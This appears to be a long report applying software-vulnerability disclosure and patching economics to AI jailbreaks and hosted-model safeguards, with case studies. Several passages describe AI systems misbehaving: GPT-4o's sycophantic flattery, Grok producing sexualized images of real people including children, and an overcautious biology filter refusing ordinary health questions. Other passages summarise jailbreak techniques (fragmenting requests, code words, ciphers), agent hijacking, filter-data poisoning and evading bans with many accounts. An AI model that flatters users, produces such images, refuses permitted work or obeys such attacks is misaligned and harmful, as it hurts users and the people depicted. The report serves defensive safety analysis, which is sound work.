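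Nappa and colleagues found a smaller benefit. Across their ten programs, fixes reached half of computers in 27 days for versions that updated silently and 41 days for versions that needed the user's help. Even Chrome's fixes took 246 days to reach 90%. This is compatible with the figure of 97% in three weeks, which covers browsers people were using, because Nappa and colleagues counted every installed copy, including those nobody opened. Their data also couldn't show when someone had uninstalled a program, so some of the copies they counted as unfixed no longer existed. The 97% figure is the better guide to attacks through web pages that people visit, and the slower figure is better for attacks that can launch a copy nobody uses.

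When the vendor runs the software on its own machines, there are no forgotten copies on customers' computers. The closest comparison in these studies is the web-hosting companies in Rescorla's sample, which managed servers for many customers. After 27 days, 71% of servers in the smallest groups (one to four servers under the same provider) were still vulnerable, compared with 15% at Verio, the largest host. Much of the apparent progress on two days of the study came from two companies updating their servers in bulk. Another host, Alabanza, fixed all its servers, but only after Slapper appeared. Rescorla inferred who ran each server from its network address, so customers may have controlled some of these servers.

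| | Who decides when to install | Measured uptake | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual updates | The operator | About 40% of OpenSSL servers in 45 days | Nothing |
| Silent updates | The vendor, unless the operator can turn them off | 97% of active Chrome browsers in 21 days | Testing the fix first, and waiting |
| Vendor-run or host-run service | The vendor or host | 85% of Verio's servers in 27 days, none of Alabanza's | Also the power to refuse a fix or install one early |

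An operator who lets the vendor decide when to install patches loses the chance to wait while others discover the faulty ones. In Beattie and colleagues' sample, half of the bad patches went unnoticed for more than 17 days. If 80% of machines install such a patch within a day, most of them have it before anyone reports the fault, although so many installations should also expose the fault sooner. The vendor can reduce the danger by first installing a fix on a few machines it chooses and watching for problems, though those machines are still exposed to any fault.

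Some operators can't accept automatic patching. Beattie and colleagues mention medical systems that regulators certify in one known configuration, which an automatic update would change. They also warn that automatic patching makes it essential to verify where a patch came from, since a machine that installs patches without checking their source would also install an attacker's code.

Customers of a vendor-run service depend on the vendor to install fixes. Verio's customers got the fix without doing anything, while Alabanza's stayed exposed for more than six weeks, even if they had read the announcement on the first day. Rescorla advised customers who care about security to ask a host how quickly it installs fixes and, where appropriate, to insist on a guarantee.

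## When new flaws keep coming: rediscovery, disclosure and repeated windows

A web host that guarantees fast fixes has to keep that promise for each flaw in its software. Schneier wrote in 2000 that there are dozens or hundreds of flaws, "all with overlapping windows", and that while one window shrinks, another ten may be growing. An attacker needs only one open window, so when flaws keep coming, it matters how often at least one window is open.

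### How often at least one window is open

The simplest model of such a stream is this report's own illustration. Suppose attackers find usable flaws in a system at random, at an average rate r, and each flaw stays open for a mean time R before the operator installs the fix. In the long run,

average number of open flaws = rR

share of time with at least one open flaw = 1 − e^(−rR)

The rule for the average is familiar from epidemiology: the number of people ill at any time equals the number who fall ill each day, times the days an illness lasts. Geer and Callas suggested applying it to software flaws in a column for USENIX (2017), an association of computing researchers. The rule for the share follows from the randomness of the finds, which makes e^(−rR) the chance that no flaw is open. With one find a month:

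| Mean time open | Average number open | Share of time exposed | Average unbroken exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.03 | 3% | 1 day |
| 7 days | 0.23 | 21% | 8 days |
| 30 days | 1 | 63% | 52 days |
| 90 days | 3 | 95% | 573 days |
| No fix ever | Keeps growing | 100% after the first find | Permanent |

An unbroken stretch of exposure lasts (e^(rR) − 1)/r on average. This average grows much faster than R because a new window often opens before the old one closes. If fixes never arrive, the first discovery exposes the system permanently, and later ones only give attackers more methods to choose from.

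The share of time a system is exposed depends only on the product of r and R. If attackers find flaws ten times as fast, defenders have to fix them ten times as fast to keep that share the same. If attackers find ten flaws a month, the system is exposed 28% of the time even when each fix takes only one day.

The average number of open flaws does not depend on whether attackers find them at random, but the share of time the system is exposed does. Suppose attackers find flaws in batches of five, one batch every five months on average, and the operator closes each batch after 30 days. The average number open is still one, but the system is exposed only 18% of the time instead of 63%, because all five flaws in a batch are open at the same time.

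### Rescorla's case against looking for flaws

Defenders can reduce rR by shortening R or by lowering r. The usual way to lower r is to search for flaws and fix them before attackers find them. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla questioned whether this helps. Finding a flaw helps only if attackers would otherwise have found it too, which is likely only if the supply of flaws is small enough to deplete.

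He starts with a researcher who is the first person to find a flaw. If the researcher reports it, the vendor releases a fix and an announcement together, and attackers then break into the machines that operators have not yet fixed. Call the cost of those intrusions C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, an attacker may find the flaw later, with probability p. That attacker exploits it in secret, at a cost of C_priv, until somebody notices, and then the public phase follows at a cost of C_pub. If no attacker ever finds it, the cost is zero. Reporting therefore reduces the expected cost of intrusions only if

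p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret and public exploitation do equal damage, p has to be above one half. Rescorla thought secret exploitation did much less damage, since few attackers take part and heavy use reveals the flaw. If it does a tenth as much, p has to be above 91%.

He cites an estimate that attackers' secrets leak after about a month. That seems short compared with how long the zero-days that Bilge and Dumitraş later identified stayed secret, but the surge in attacks they saw after disclosure supports his view that most of the damage happens once a flaw is public.

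To estimate p, Rescorla assumes that people find flaws in random order. The chance that somebody finds a given flaw again is then no higher than the share of all flaws that anyone finds during the product's life:

p ≤ flaws found / flaws in total

If there are so many flaws that years of searching barely reduce their number, p is close to zero. Attackers then learn from each report about a flaw they would probably never have found, and no benefit offsets C_pub.

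If the supply runs down, somebody eventually finds every flaw and p is one. The inequality then favors reporting if the timing of intrusions doesn't matter. But most people would rather suffer a break-in years from now than today, so Rescorla discounted later intrusions by 3% to 12% a year, as economists do with money. At 3%, reporting is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker does at least 12% more damage than discovery by a researcher. At 12%, it has to do at least 52% more. He doubted that the difference was even 10%.

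For evidence on the supply, he took 1,391 flaws from ICAT, a US government index, and worked out how old each was when somebody found it. He also examined four operating system releases separately, including Windows NT 4.0, and found no clear fall in the rate of discovery for any of them. Among flaws introduced in each year from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a significant decline. Pooling all the data, which exaggerates any decline because the newer programs had not existed long enough to have old flaws, gave a half-life of about 2.5 years. (A later passage in the paper has three and a half. The exponential curve he fitted implies 2.8.)

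These results do not show that the supply of flaws is inexhaustible. One of the four releases had only 39 recorded flaws, too few to reveal a slow decline. Rescorla concedes that the data are in bad shape and concludes only that nobody has shown that finding flaws is worth the effort. He recommends moving some of that effort into faster patching and better recovery from attacks, but thinks research into new classes of flaw might well be worthwhile.

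### How often people find the same flaw twice

In *Paper announcement*, a reply on the Bugtraq mailing list, Cramer (2004) immediately objected to the assumption of random order because discoveries cluster. When the community recognizes a new type of flaw, people test old software for it. Reports of cross-site scripting, a way of slipping hostile code into web pages, had risen sharply over the previous two years for this reason. People who search for the same thing in the same place will often find the same flaw, however many other flaws the program has.

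In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment looked for actual cases of rediscovery in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, which credited outside reporters for 182 flaws. For 14 of them, he confirmed from published accounts or by email that two or three parties had found the flaw independently. He suggests that, besides new classes of flaw, rediscovery happens because researchers use similar tools, the security-critical part of a program may be small, and a new product attracts many people who come across its most obvious mistakes.

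In a larger count, *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, and found that 12.7% had been reported independently by at least two parties. The last column below, calculated for this report, gives the ratio of C_priv to C_pub above which Rescorla's inequality would favor reporting if p equaled the measured rate.

| Software | Flaws | Reported again | Ratio needed |
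|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft products, 2002–2004 | 182 | 7.7% | 12 |
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 10.8% | 8 |
| Firefox, 2012–2016 | 472 | 14.0% | 6 |
| Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 21.9% | 3.6 |
| OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | 57 | 3.5% | 28 |

Ozment's 7.7% rediscovery rate refutes the claim that rediscovery is negligible, as he argued, but it doesn't reverse Rescorla's conclusion. That would still require secret exploitation to do 12 times as much damage as public exploitation.

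But the measured rates are probably well below the true p. Researchers have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is public, so the count stops after weeks or months, while an attacker may have years to find the same flaw. Records are also incomplete. Two groups found Heartbleed within days of each other, yet OpenSSL's list credits only one. For Chrome and Android, over 60% of the recorded rediscoveries came within a month of the original report. This suggests a vendor who takes a few months to release a fix gives others time to find the flaw, although the figure may partly reflect how soon the counting stops.

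Some evidence also suggests that p is low for the flaws that matter most. Herr and colleagues cite a RAND study of a private collection of zero-days, which found that outsiders publicly disclosed only 5.76% of the flaws within a year. The bug-reporting company Bugcrowd told them that rediscovery was rarest for its most severe flaws, at 16.9%, compared with 28.1% for the next level down. Flaws that skilled attackers keep for themselves may be harder to find than the ones researchers report.

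Later work found that the supply of flaws does decline, but slowly. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter traced 140 flaws through the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers make security a priority. Reports of flaws that dated from before the first version studied fell significantly over 7.5 years. The median lifetime of those flaws was still at least 2.6 years, close to Rescorla's best-case half-life. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. They found that both programs became more secure with age, although today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code.

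AI has since made duplicate finds much more common in some projects. In April 2026, Greg KH (2026) reported in the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that the Linux kernel's developers were receiving reports of the same flaw from different groups within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Another contributor argued that developers should treat any flaw found with a language model as already public, because someone else who asks a similar question will get a similar answer. In the same discussion, Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that perhaps a third of Samba's valid security bugs were reported more than once. At that rate, the ratio in the last column falls to 2. If p approaches one within days, discounting makes no difference either, and reporting is the better choice as long as secret exploitation does any harm.

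However, these duplicates come from people who report flaws, and attackers may search differently. According to figures for the first half of 2026 from the security company VulnCheck, reported by CyberScoop, attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. This is weak evidence either way, because the strongest bug-finding models were not available for the whole period, and a flaw that a defender fixes in time should not appear among the exploited ones.

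### What a disclosure deadline achieves

The discussion so far has assumed that the vendor fixes every reported flaw. In practice vendors sometimes delay or do nothing, and a threat to publish the flaw can change that. According to Ozment's summary of the economics, Arora and colleagues compared flaws that researchers published at once with flaws they first reported privately. Immediate publication made vendors more likely to release a patch and quicker to do so. It also increased attacks, so the public could still end up worse off.

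Arora, Telang and Xu modeled how long a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which at the time gave vendors 45 days, should wait before publishing a flaw. A vendor prefers to take its time writing a patch because haste costs money, but the longer it takes, the more likely it is that an attacker has found the flaw independently. In their model, the coordinator should set a deadline earlier than the vendor would like, rather than publish immediately or keep the flaw secret forever, even when some users never install the patch. Cavusoglu and colleagues found that the best deadline varies with the difficulty of the patch, the danger of the flaw and the users affected. They also found that when a flaw affects several vendors, no deadline can guarantee that all of them will act.

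Ozment objects that Arora, Telang and Xu never weighed the harm of early disclosure against the risk of rediscovery. Whether a disclosure deadline reduces expected damage can depend on that risk, as an invented example shows. Suppose a deadline cuts the time to a fix from 120 days to 60, but one vendor in ten misses it and the coordinator publishes the flaw unfixed. If attackers have a 0.1% chance per day of finding the flaw, the deadline lowers their chance of finding it before the fix from 11.3% to 5.8%. The deadline then reduces expected damage only if a flaw that attackers find in secret does more than about 1.8 times as much damage as one published without a fix. If the daily chance is 1%, the deadline lowers the chance from 70% to 45%, and the secret discovery needs to do only more than about 0.4 times as much damage.

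More rediscovery is therefore a reason for shorter deadlines, but not for developers to give up coordination. As Bagnall points out, language models also make it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into an exploit, so it becomes more important for everyone to patch at the same time. In Rescorla's terms, AI raises C_pub as well as p.

### Publishing a jailbreak

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe warned against applying this debate's conclusions directly to AI. Publishing a software flaw often favors defenders, because a fix is usually possible and the vendor can distribute it. They argued that publishing AI research may not favor them, because some of the misuse it enables has no comparable fix.

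When a provider hosts the model, a fix for a jailbreak reaches every user at once, so C_pub covers only the time between publication and the fix, and even a small p can justify telling the provider. Rescorla noted in a footnote that his conclusion might change if vendors could fix flaws without disclosing them. He doubted that vendors of shipped software could do this, but the provider of a hosted model never releases its patch for attackers to study. Telling the provider privately does less harm than publishing, so publication is mainly useful as a threat against a provider that ignores the report, though it also lets other providers check their own models.

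Publication does nothing to repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. It informs attackers, who can use the jailbreak on those copies for as long as the copies exist. It also informs companies that run the model behind their own filters, and the makers of later models, who can train against the attack. If B is the value of that knowledge to defenders, publishing pays when

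p × (C_priv + C_pub) + B > C_pub

This extends Rescorla's inequality, and he did not propose the extension. If C_pub is 100, C_priv is 10 and p is one half, B must exceed 45 to justify publishing. C_pub is likely to be large because old copies never receive a fix, so the case for publishing rests mostly on B, or on a p so high that attackers would soon have the jailbreak anyway. Publishing a jailbreak that anybody could find in ten minutes gives attackers little they lacked, but one that took a team of experts a day could help them more, so the experts may do better to share it only with developers.

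### Whether jailbreaks can be counted

All these formulas require a count of flaws, and it is unclear whether jailbreaks can be counted. Even in software, Ozment and Schechter found it hardest to decide whether a group of related reports described one flaw or several, and they merged closely related flaws found within a few days of each other. Still, a programmer can point to the faulty lines of code, and two exploits use the same flaw if correcting those lines stops both. A jailbreak has no faulty lines to correct, and retraining a model may stop one wording but not a paraphrase, so whether the two count as one flaw or two depends on the fix.

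According to the *USENIX* column, the fundamental question about software flaws is whether they are sparse or dense. If they are sparse, each fix brings the software closer to having none, but if they are dense, fixing them one by one achieves very little. The same question applies to jailbreaks.

The argument that flaws are dense starts from the practically endless number of possible inputs. A developer can train against only a tiny sample of them, and each known jailbreak may be one of a vast number that work. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, supports this view. The Institute found universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that override safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system it examined.

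The argument that developers can close whole families of attack draws on software history. Cramer's clusters exist because many flaws share a cause, and a defender who understands the cause can look for all of them. Defenses can also work against attacks that nobody has seen yet. OpenBSD's developers randomized the way programs use memory, which makes many flaws less dangerous even if nobody finds them. A filter that checks a model's answers for dangerous biology might similarly stop many jailbreaks, whatever their wording.

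Testers' working time is the best available evidence of how hard new flaws are to find. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the Institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Davies (2025), an Institute researcher, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months for some models. Getting a model to help with biological weapons or similar misuse took about 5 hours, while other harmful requests took about 10 minutes. Times also varied widely by company, with about 30 minutes for some providers' latest models and 5 hours for others.

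Greater capability alone does not explain why safeguards improved, since capability scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Davies attributes the improvement to deliberate investment by companies, concentrated on a subset of requests, which would explain why biology is so much better protected than other areas.

If testers try ideas at a steady pace and each idea has the same chance of working, a 40-fold increase in the time needed to find one that works means the fixes stopped 97.5% of the ideas that used to work. The remaining 2.5% are still enough for an expert to get in within a working day. Real testers learn from each failure and do not pick ideas at random, so the percentage is only a rough guide.

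These figures are consistent with both views. Developers may have closed many families of attack, or they may have removed some of the attacks from one enormous space. To tell the two apart, testers would have to attack the same system repeatedly, with the developer fixing each jailbreak before the next attempt. If families can be closed, the time needed to find the next jailbreak should keep rising, and each new one should look unlike the last. If the space is too large to exhaust, fixing single jailbreaks should barely change that time. The Institute's figures compare different models, so they cannot show which view is right.

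The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports on a 2026 test in which the Institute spent six hours developing a jailbreak for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from checking whether the final version was effective.

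The repeated-window formula needs only the rate at which attackers find new jailbreaks, which can be measured even if nobody can count all the jailbreaks that exist. Suppose that attackers together spend 35 expert hours a month on a model, and that each fix stops only the jailbreak it was written for. Both assumptions are invented for this example, which combines them with the 10 minutes and 7 hours from Davies's talk.

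| Effort per jailbreak | New jailbreaks a month | Time exposed, one-day fix | Time exposed, 30-day fix | Wait until permanent exposure, no fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 210 | 99.9% | 100% | 3.4 hours |
| 7 hours | 5 | 15% | 99.3% | 6 days |

Making jailbreaks 42 times harder to find helps a provider greatly if it fixes them within a day, but hardly at all if it takes a month. For a downloaded copy that nobody fixes, it delays permanent exposure by about six days. That delay may be only about ten hours, because Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. If fixes can close whole families of attack, the number of new jailbreaks the provider faces should also fall over time from five a month, while the downloaded copy stays unchanged.

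## What the provider of a hosted model controls

The provider in the last example faced five new jailbreaks a month, fixed each within a day, and was still open to attack 15% of the time. That figure holds only if the provider notices each jailbreak, writes a fix that works, and installs it on every version of the model that attackers can reach, and if the fix then stops the harm. Hosting gives a provider almost complete control over installation but much less over the other steps.

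### Noticing an attack

A provider's filters can check requests and answers in real time, and slower programs can review stored conversations later. Providers also look for jailbreaks outside these conversations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for example, pays people who report universal jailbreaks and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked login details.

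Searching for a jailbreak tends to leave traces. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute tested the company's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025. By the later rounds, the testers set off many alerts before they had a universal jailbreak, and OpenAI expects that this would get an ordinary attacker banned. An outsider would have had a harder time, because the testers had inside information and OpenAI had switched off its bans for them.

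A finished jailbreak is easier to hide than the search for one. It works because the real-time filters miss it, so the provider may find it only by reviewing stored conversations, which some customers don't want a provider to keep. Anthropic required 30 days of data retention when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company uses the data to study and stop jailbreaks, and acknowledges that the policy has real drawbacks with customers.

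Anthropic later relaxed it. According to *Made with Fable 5.1*, eligible business customers can use the model with no data retention until a new system is ready. That system will store the data on cloud servers the customer controls, and customers will do any human review themselves by default. Until it is ready, Anthropic will probably have little to study if a jailbreak gets past the real-time filters on such an account.

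### From one example to a thousand

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) was the first direct test of how well a provider can block a jailbreak after seeing it only a few times. It used six known jailbreak strategies, including one that hides a harmful request inside a half-finished table or program, one that approaches the request gradually over a long conversation, and one that writes it in cipher.

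For each strategy, the defender saw between one and 25 successful examples. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations that kept the trick but changed the harmful request. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of harmless requests and used the mix to retrain an input filter. This filter is a small model that checks each request before the main model answers it. It protected OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open-weight models in turn.

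The filter, retrained after one example of each strategy, cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by 99.6%. It cut the success rate of variants the defender had not seen, such as Morse code in place of a simpler cipher, by 93.6%. Of the five defenses the researchers compared, retraining worked best on both. Filtering by text patterns also worked well on familiar attacks but much worse on variants.

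When the researchers retrained the filter on the original examples alone, an average of 12% of attacks across both kinds still succeeded, compared with 1.3% when they used the full set of imitations.

Peng and colleagues counted how often each system refused harmless requests from a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. All five defenses increased refusals, and retraining increased them least. They acknowledge that retraining probably did better partly because it used harmless requests from the same collection as the test.

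The test counts examples instead of hours, so it doesn't show how long a real response takes. It also assumes that the provider can recognize a successful jailbreak after the answer has gone out, and this step fails without stored data. Nobody tested the retrained filter against attackers who knew how it worked.

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's safeguards now include the method, but that attackers can corrupt the retraining step by slipping bad examples into the data. Other adaptive defenses need more examples. The defense in *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) detected 3.3% of attacks when it started with no stored knowledge of them, and 80% after an average of 90 hostile prompts.

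How long it takes to collect examples depends on the attackers as well as the method. If a fix needs n examples, attackers use the jailbreak λ times a day, and the provider notices a share m of those uses, then

waiting time ≈ n / (mλ)

Suppose attackers use a jailbreak 100 times a day and the provider notices a tenth of those uses. The provider collects one example in about two and a half hours and 90 in nine days. If an attacker uses the jailbreak once a week and the provider always notices, it collects one example in a week and 90 in 21 months. If m is zero, the provider has to wait for somebody to report the jailbreak.

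### What a partial fix leaves open

Even the best filter in the experiment let some attacks through, so the danger drops when the provider installs it but does not reach zero. Suppose a fix arrives after R days and stops a share q of attempts. If attackers keep trying at the same rate, the danger over T days equals that of

R + (1 − q)(T − R)

fully open days. Over one year, this gives:

| Share of attempts the fix stops | Fix after 1 day | Fix after 30 days |
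|---|---|---|
| 93.6% (unseen variants in Peng and colleagues' test) | 24 | 51 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 33 |
| 99.6% (familiar attacks in the same test) | 2.5 | 31 |
| 100% | 1 | 30 |

A provider that already responds within a day gains little from responding faster, since it can save at most one day. Raising the share of blocked attempts from 93.6% to 99.6% saves 22 days. For a provider that takes a month to respond, responding faster still matters more than blocking a larger share of attempts.

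Some weaknesses need a new design instead of more examples. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers beat an earlier Anthropic system that checked requests and answers separately. Some split a harmful request into pieces and scattered them through innocent-looking material, while others had the model answer in code words that only the request explained. Anthropic replaced that system with a filter that reads each answer together with the request. To save money, Anthropic screens all traffic with a very cheap check on the model's internal activity and passes only suspicious exchanges to stronger filters.

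The new system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the system Anthropic described in 2025. At ten million exchanges a day, it would flag 5,000 instead of 38,000. In over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because an intermediate version had passed the same kind of test, and experts outside the testing program still found universal jailbreaks for it, with much effort and automated tools.

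Attack methods also improved soon afterwards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute developed an automated attack that improves itself using only the model's responses. The Institute's testers later took hours to find a jailbreak that worked on Fable 5 in a single exchange, and days to extend it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. At the end of June, Anthropic maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The Institute's result and Anthropic's claim can both be true if the Institute's jailbreak worked on only some kinds of request.

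### Installing a fix and taking one back

A provider can deploy a finished fix directly, as CERT/CC points out, and can first test it in a way that ordinary operators can't. For example, Cunningham and colleagues measured their 0.05% figure by running the filter in the background on live traffic. Beattie and colleagues advised operators to wait while others discovered the faulty patches, but a provider can find many of the faults itself before any user notices.

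Tests still miss problems. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable.

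If the rollout and rollback of OpenAI's update each happened evenly over a day, the average user had the faulty version for about four days. The rollback took only a quarter of that time, so most of the delay came from recognizing the problem. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had said it felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

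A provider can leave an overcautious filter in place longer than a permissive one, because refusing too much seems safer than refusing too little. Fable 5's biology filter redirected many ordinary health questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced on 7 August that an update had reduced these redirections by about 85%. By then the model had been publicly available for about 40 days.

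Old versions make a fix harder to install. Retraining a model's own safeguards creates a new version and leaves the old one unchanged, and customers often stay with the version they built their products on. A filter is a separate program, so the provider can put it in front of every version at once. Anthropic's revised biology filter, for instance, covers both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

As long as the public can use an unrepaired version of a hosted model, that version's share of the traffic hardly matters for misuse, because an attacker can choose it. This is true even if 95% of the provider's traffic goes to the repaired model. By contrast, if 95% of web servers have a fix, an attacker cannot use the flaw on those servers.

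The provider can retire that version but may need old models itself. OpenAI could undo its update only because it still had the previous GPT-4o. When Fable 5's cybersecurity filter blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, under its own safeguards. This lowers the damage per successful attack in the harm integral, because an attacker who gets past the older model's safeguards has a weaker model to work with.

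Providers sometimes choose to delay a fix for some customers. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic blocked a known technique for distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its output. The change would break some customers' software, so Anthropic applied it only to new accounts. Older accounts will get it with future models.

### Cutting off accounts

A filter that misses a small share of attempts gives little protection if attackers can keep trying. Suppose a filter misses 1% of attempts at random and the provider bans an account after ten blocked attempts. An attacker with one account has about a 10% chance of success before the ban, but an attacker with 50 accounts has over a 99% chance. Attackers can get that many accounts, since Anthropic reports that distillation often involves thousands of fake ones. Bans therefore work best when new accounts are expensive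 or hard to get, such as when the provider checks identities.

Such checks also help a provider restrict access without shutting everyone out. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using it and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order. Suspending a model for everyone is the bluntest control a provider has, and it takes effect immediately.

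### Four windows with dates

Providers seldom publish both the date a flaw went live and the date they fixed it. These four cases have enough dates to measure at least part of the window.

| Case | Flaw in service | First effective step | Later step | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Date not published | Fix within one business day of the report | None reported | At most one business day from report to fix |
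| GPT-4o, 2025 | 24 April | New instructions, late on 27 April | Rollback complete, 29 April | 3 days to the first step, 5 to the second |
| Fable 5, 2026 | 9 June | Model withdrawn, 12 June | Returned with a new filter, 1 July | 3 days open, then 19 days offline |
| Grok image edits, 2025–26 | 29 December | Paying users only, 8 or 9 January | Partial block, 14 January | 10 or 11 days to the first step, 16 to the second |

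In the first and fastest case, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. CAISI's testers combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent, and could then take over the session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. NIST, the US standards agency, confirms that CAISI's work led to security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic, but the one-day repair time is OpenAI's own figure. The flaws were partly ordinary software bugs, so the case is better evidence of how fast a company can repair its own servers than of how fast it can fix a jailbreak.

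OpenAI's biological testing is closer to the jailbreak case. It produced more than a dozen detailed reports between May and August 2025. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, or retrained filters. It met the testers about once a week, but it has not published how long each fix took. Some of the work was on prototypes, which can be fixed before any public exposure.

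The Fable 5 case is harder to interpret. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. CNAS writes that the government acted after Anthropic failed to fix the jailbreak immediately and disable access. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the finding minor. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model could write the same demonstration code.

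Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The company was also negotiating with the government during the 19 days Fable 5 was offline, so that period doesn't measure how long the filter took. If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented little harm, since attackers could have got the same help elsewhere.

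The episode led Anthropic to work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which would help decide how fast to respond. In Anthropic's draft, the score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Assessors can raise the score if a fix is unlikely soon. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

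### Control used late

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. The Independent, in a report carried by Newswav, said that X offered users a feature for altering real photographs from 29 December 2025. Users could ask Grok to undress people in photographs or put them in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. Users did not need a jailbreak, because the safeguards did not block these requests.

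In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. That is about 490,000 a day, about 14 times the rate of the previous nine days. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the images, or about 200,000 a day, were sexualized images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition that included men and children. It estimated about three million sexualized images over 11 days (about 270,000 a day), including more than 23,000 of children (about 2,100 a day). It extrapolated the figure for children from 101 images in a sample of 20,000, so sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

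X had the means to act sooner. On 3 January its safety team blamed users and threatened to suspend their accounts, and Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) found no sign of a change to Grok itself. On 8 January (9 January according to The Independent), X limited image creation to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. X already sold subscriptions, so restricting the feature to subscribers was probably not hard, and the delay looks more like a choice than a technical limitation. Making the change on 3 January might have prevented up to a million sexualized images, though fewer if paying users had continued to create them.

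According to DW, X announced on 14 January that it had blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothing, including for paying users. Conger and colleagues found that the block did not cover Grok's own app or website, and that Grok's account on X still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reported on 3 February that Grok still made such images even when reporters told it that the people shown had not consented. By then the large volume of public images had stopped, but the window of exposure for private use was still open after 36 days.

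Closing it would not have removed the images already made. According to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, 29% of the sexualized images of children in the sample were still on X on 15 January. X could delete those because it also ran the site. A provider cannot delete saved copies or private answers, so Peng and colleagues warn against relying on rapid response alone where a single answer could do serious harm.

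### What attackers still choose

Attackers decide how hard to search for a jailbreak and when to use what they find. A provider that learns of jailbreaks by seeing them used cannot fix one that an attacker is saving for later. The jailbreak may stop working by accident if the provider changes a filter or replaces the model, but otherwise it stays available. The one day to a fix therefore starts when the provider first notices the jailbreak in use, which may be long after the attacker found it.

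Attackers can also go to another provider. Suppose five providers offer models of similar ability, and each is open to attack 15% of the time, independently of the others. At least one is then open to attack 1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 56% of the time. If one of the five eliminated its exposure, the figure would fall only to 48%.

If the same jailbreaks work on all five models, and the providers share reports and install their fixes at the same time, their windows coincide and attackers find a vulnerable model only 15% of the time. CNAS proposes that the US government collect reports of new jailbreaks, test each one on models from different companies and coordinate information sharing. This would help only where a model's provider takes part and can still change the model.

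## What the developer of an open-weight model gives up and keeps

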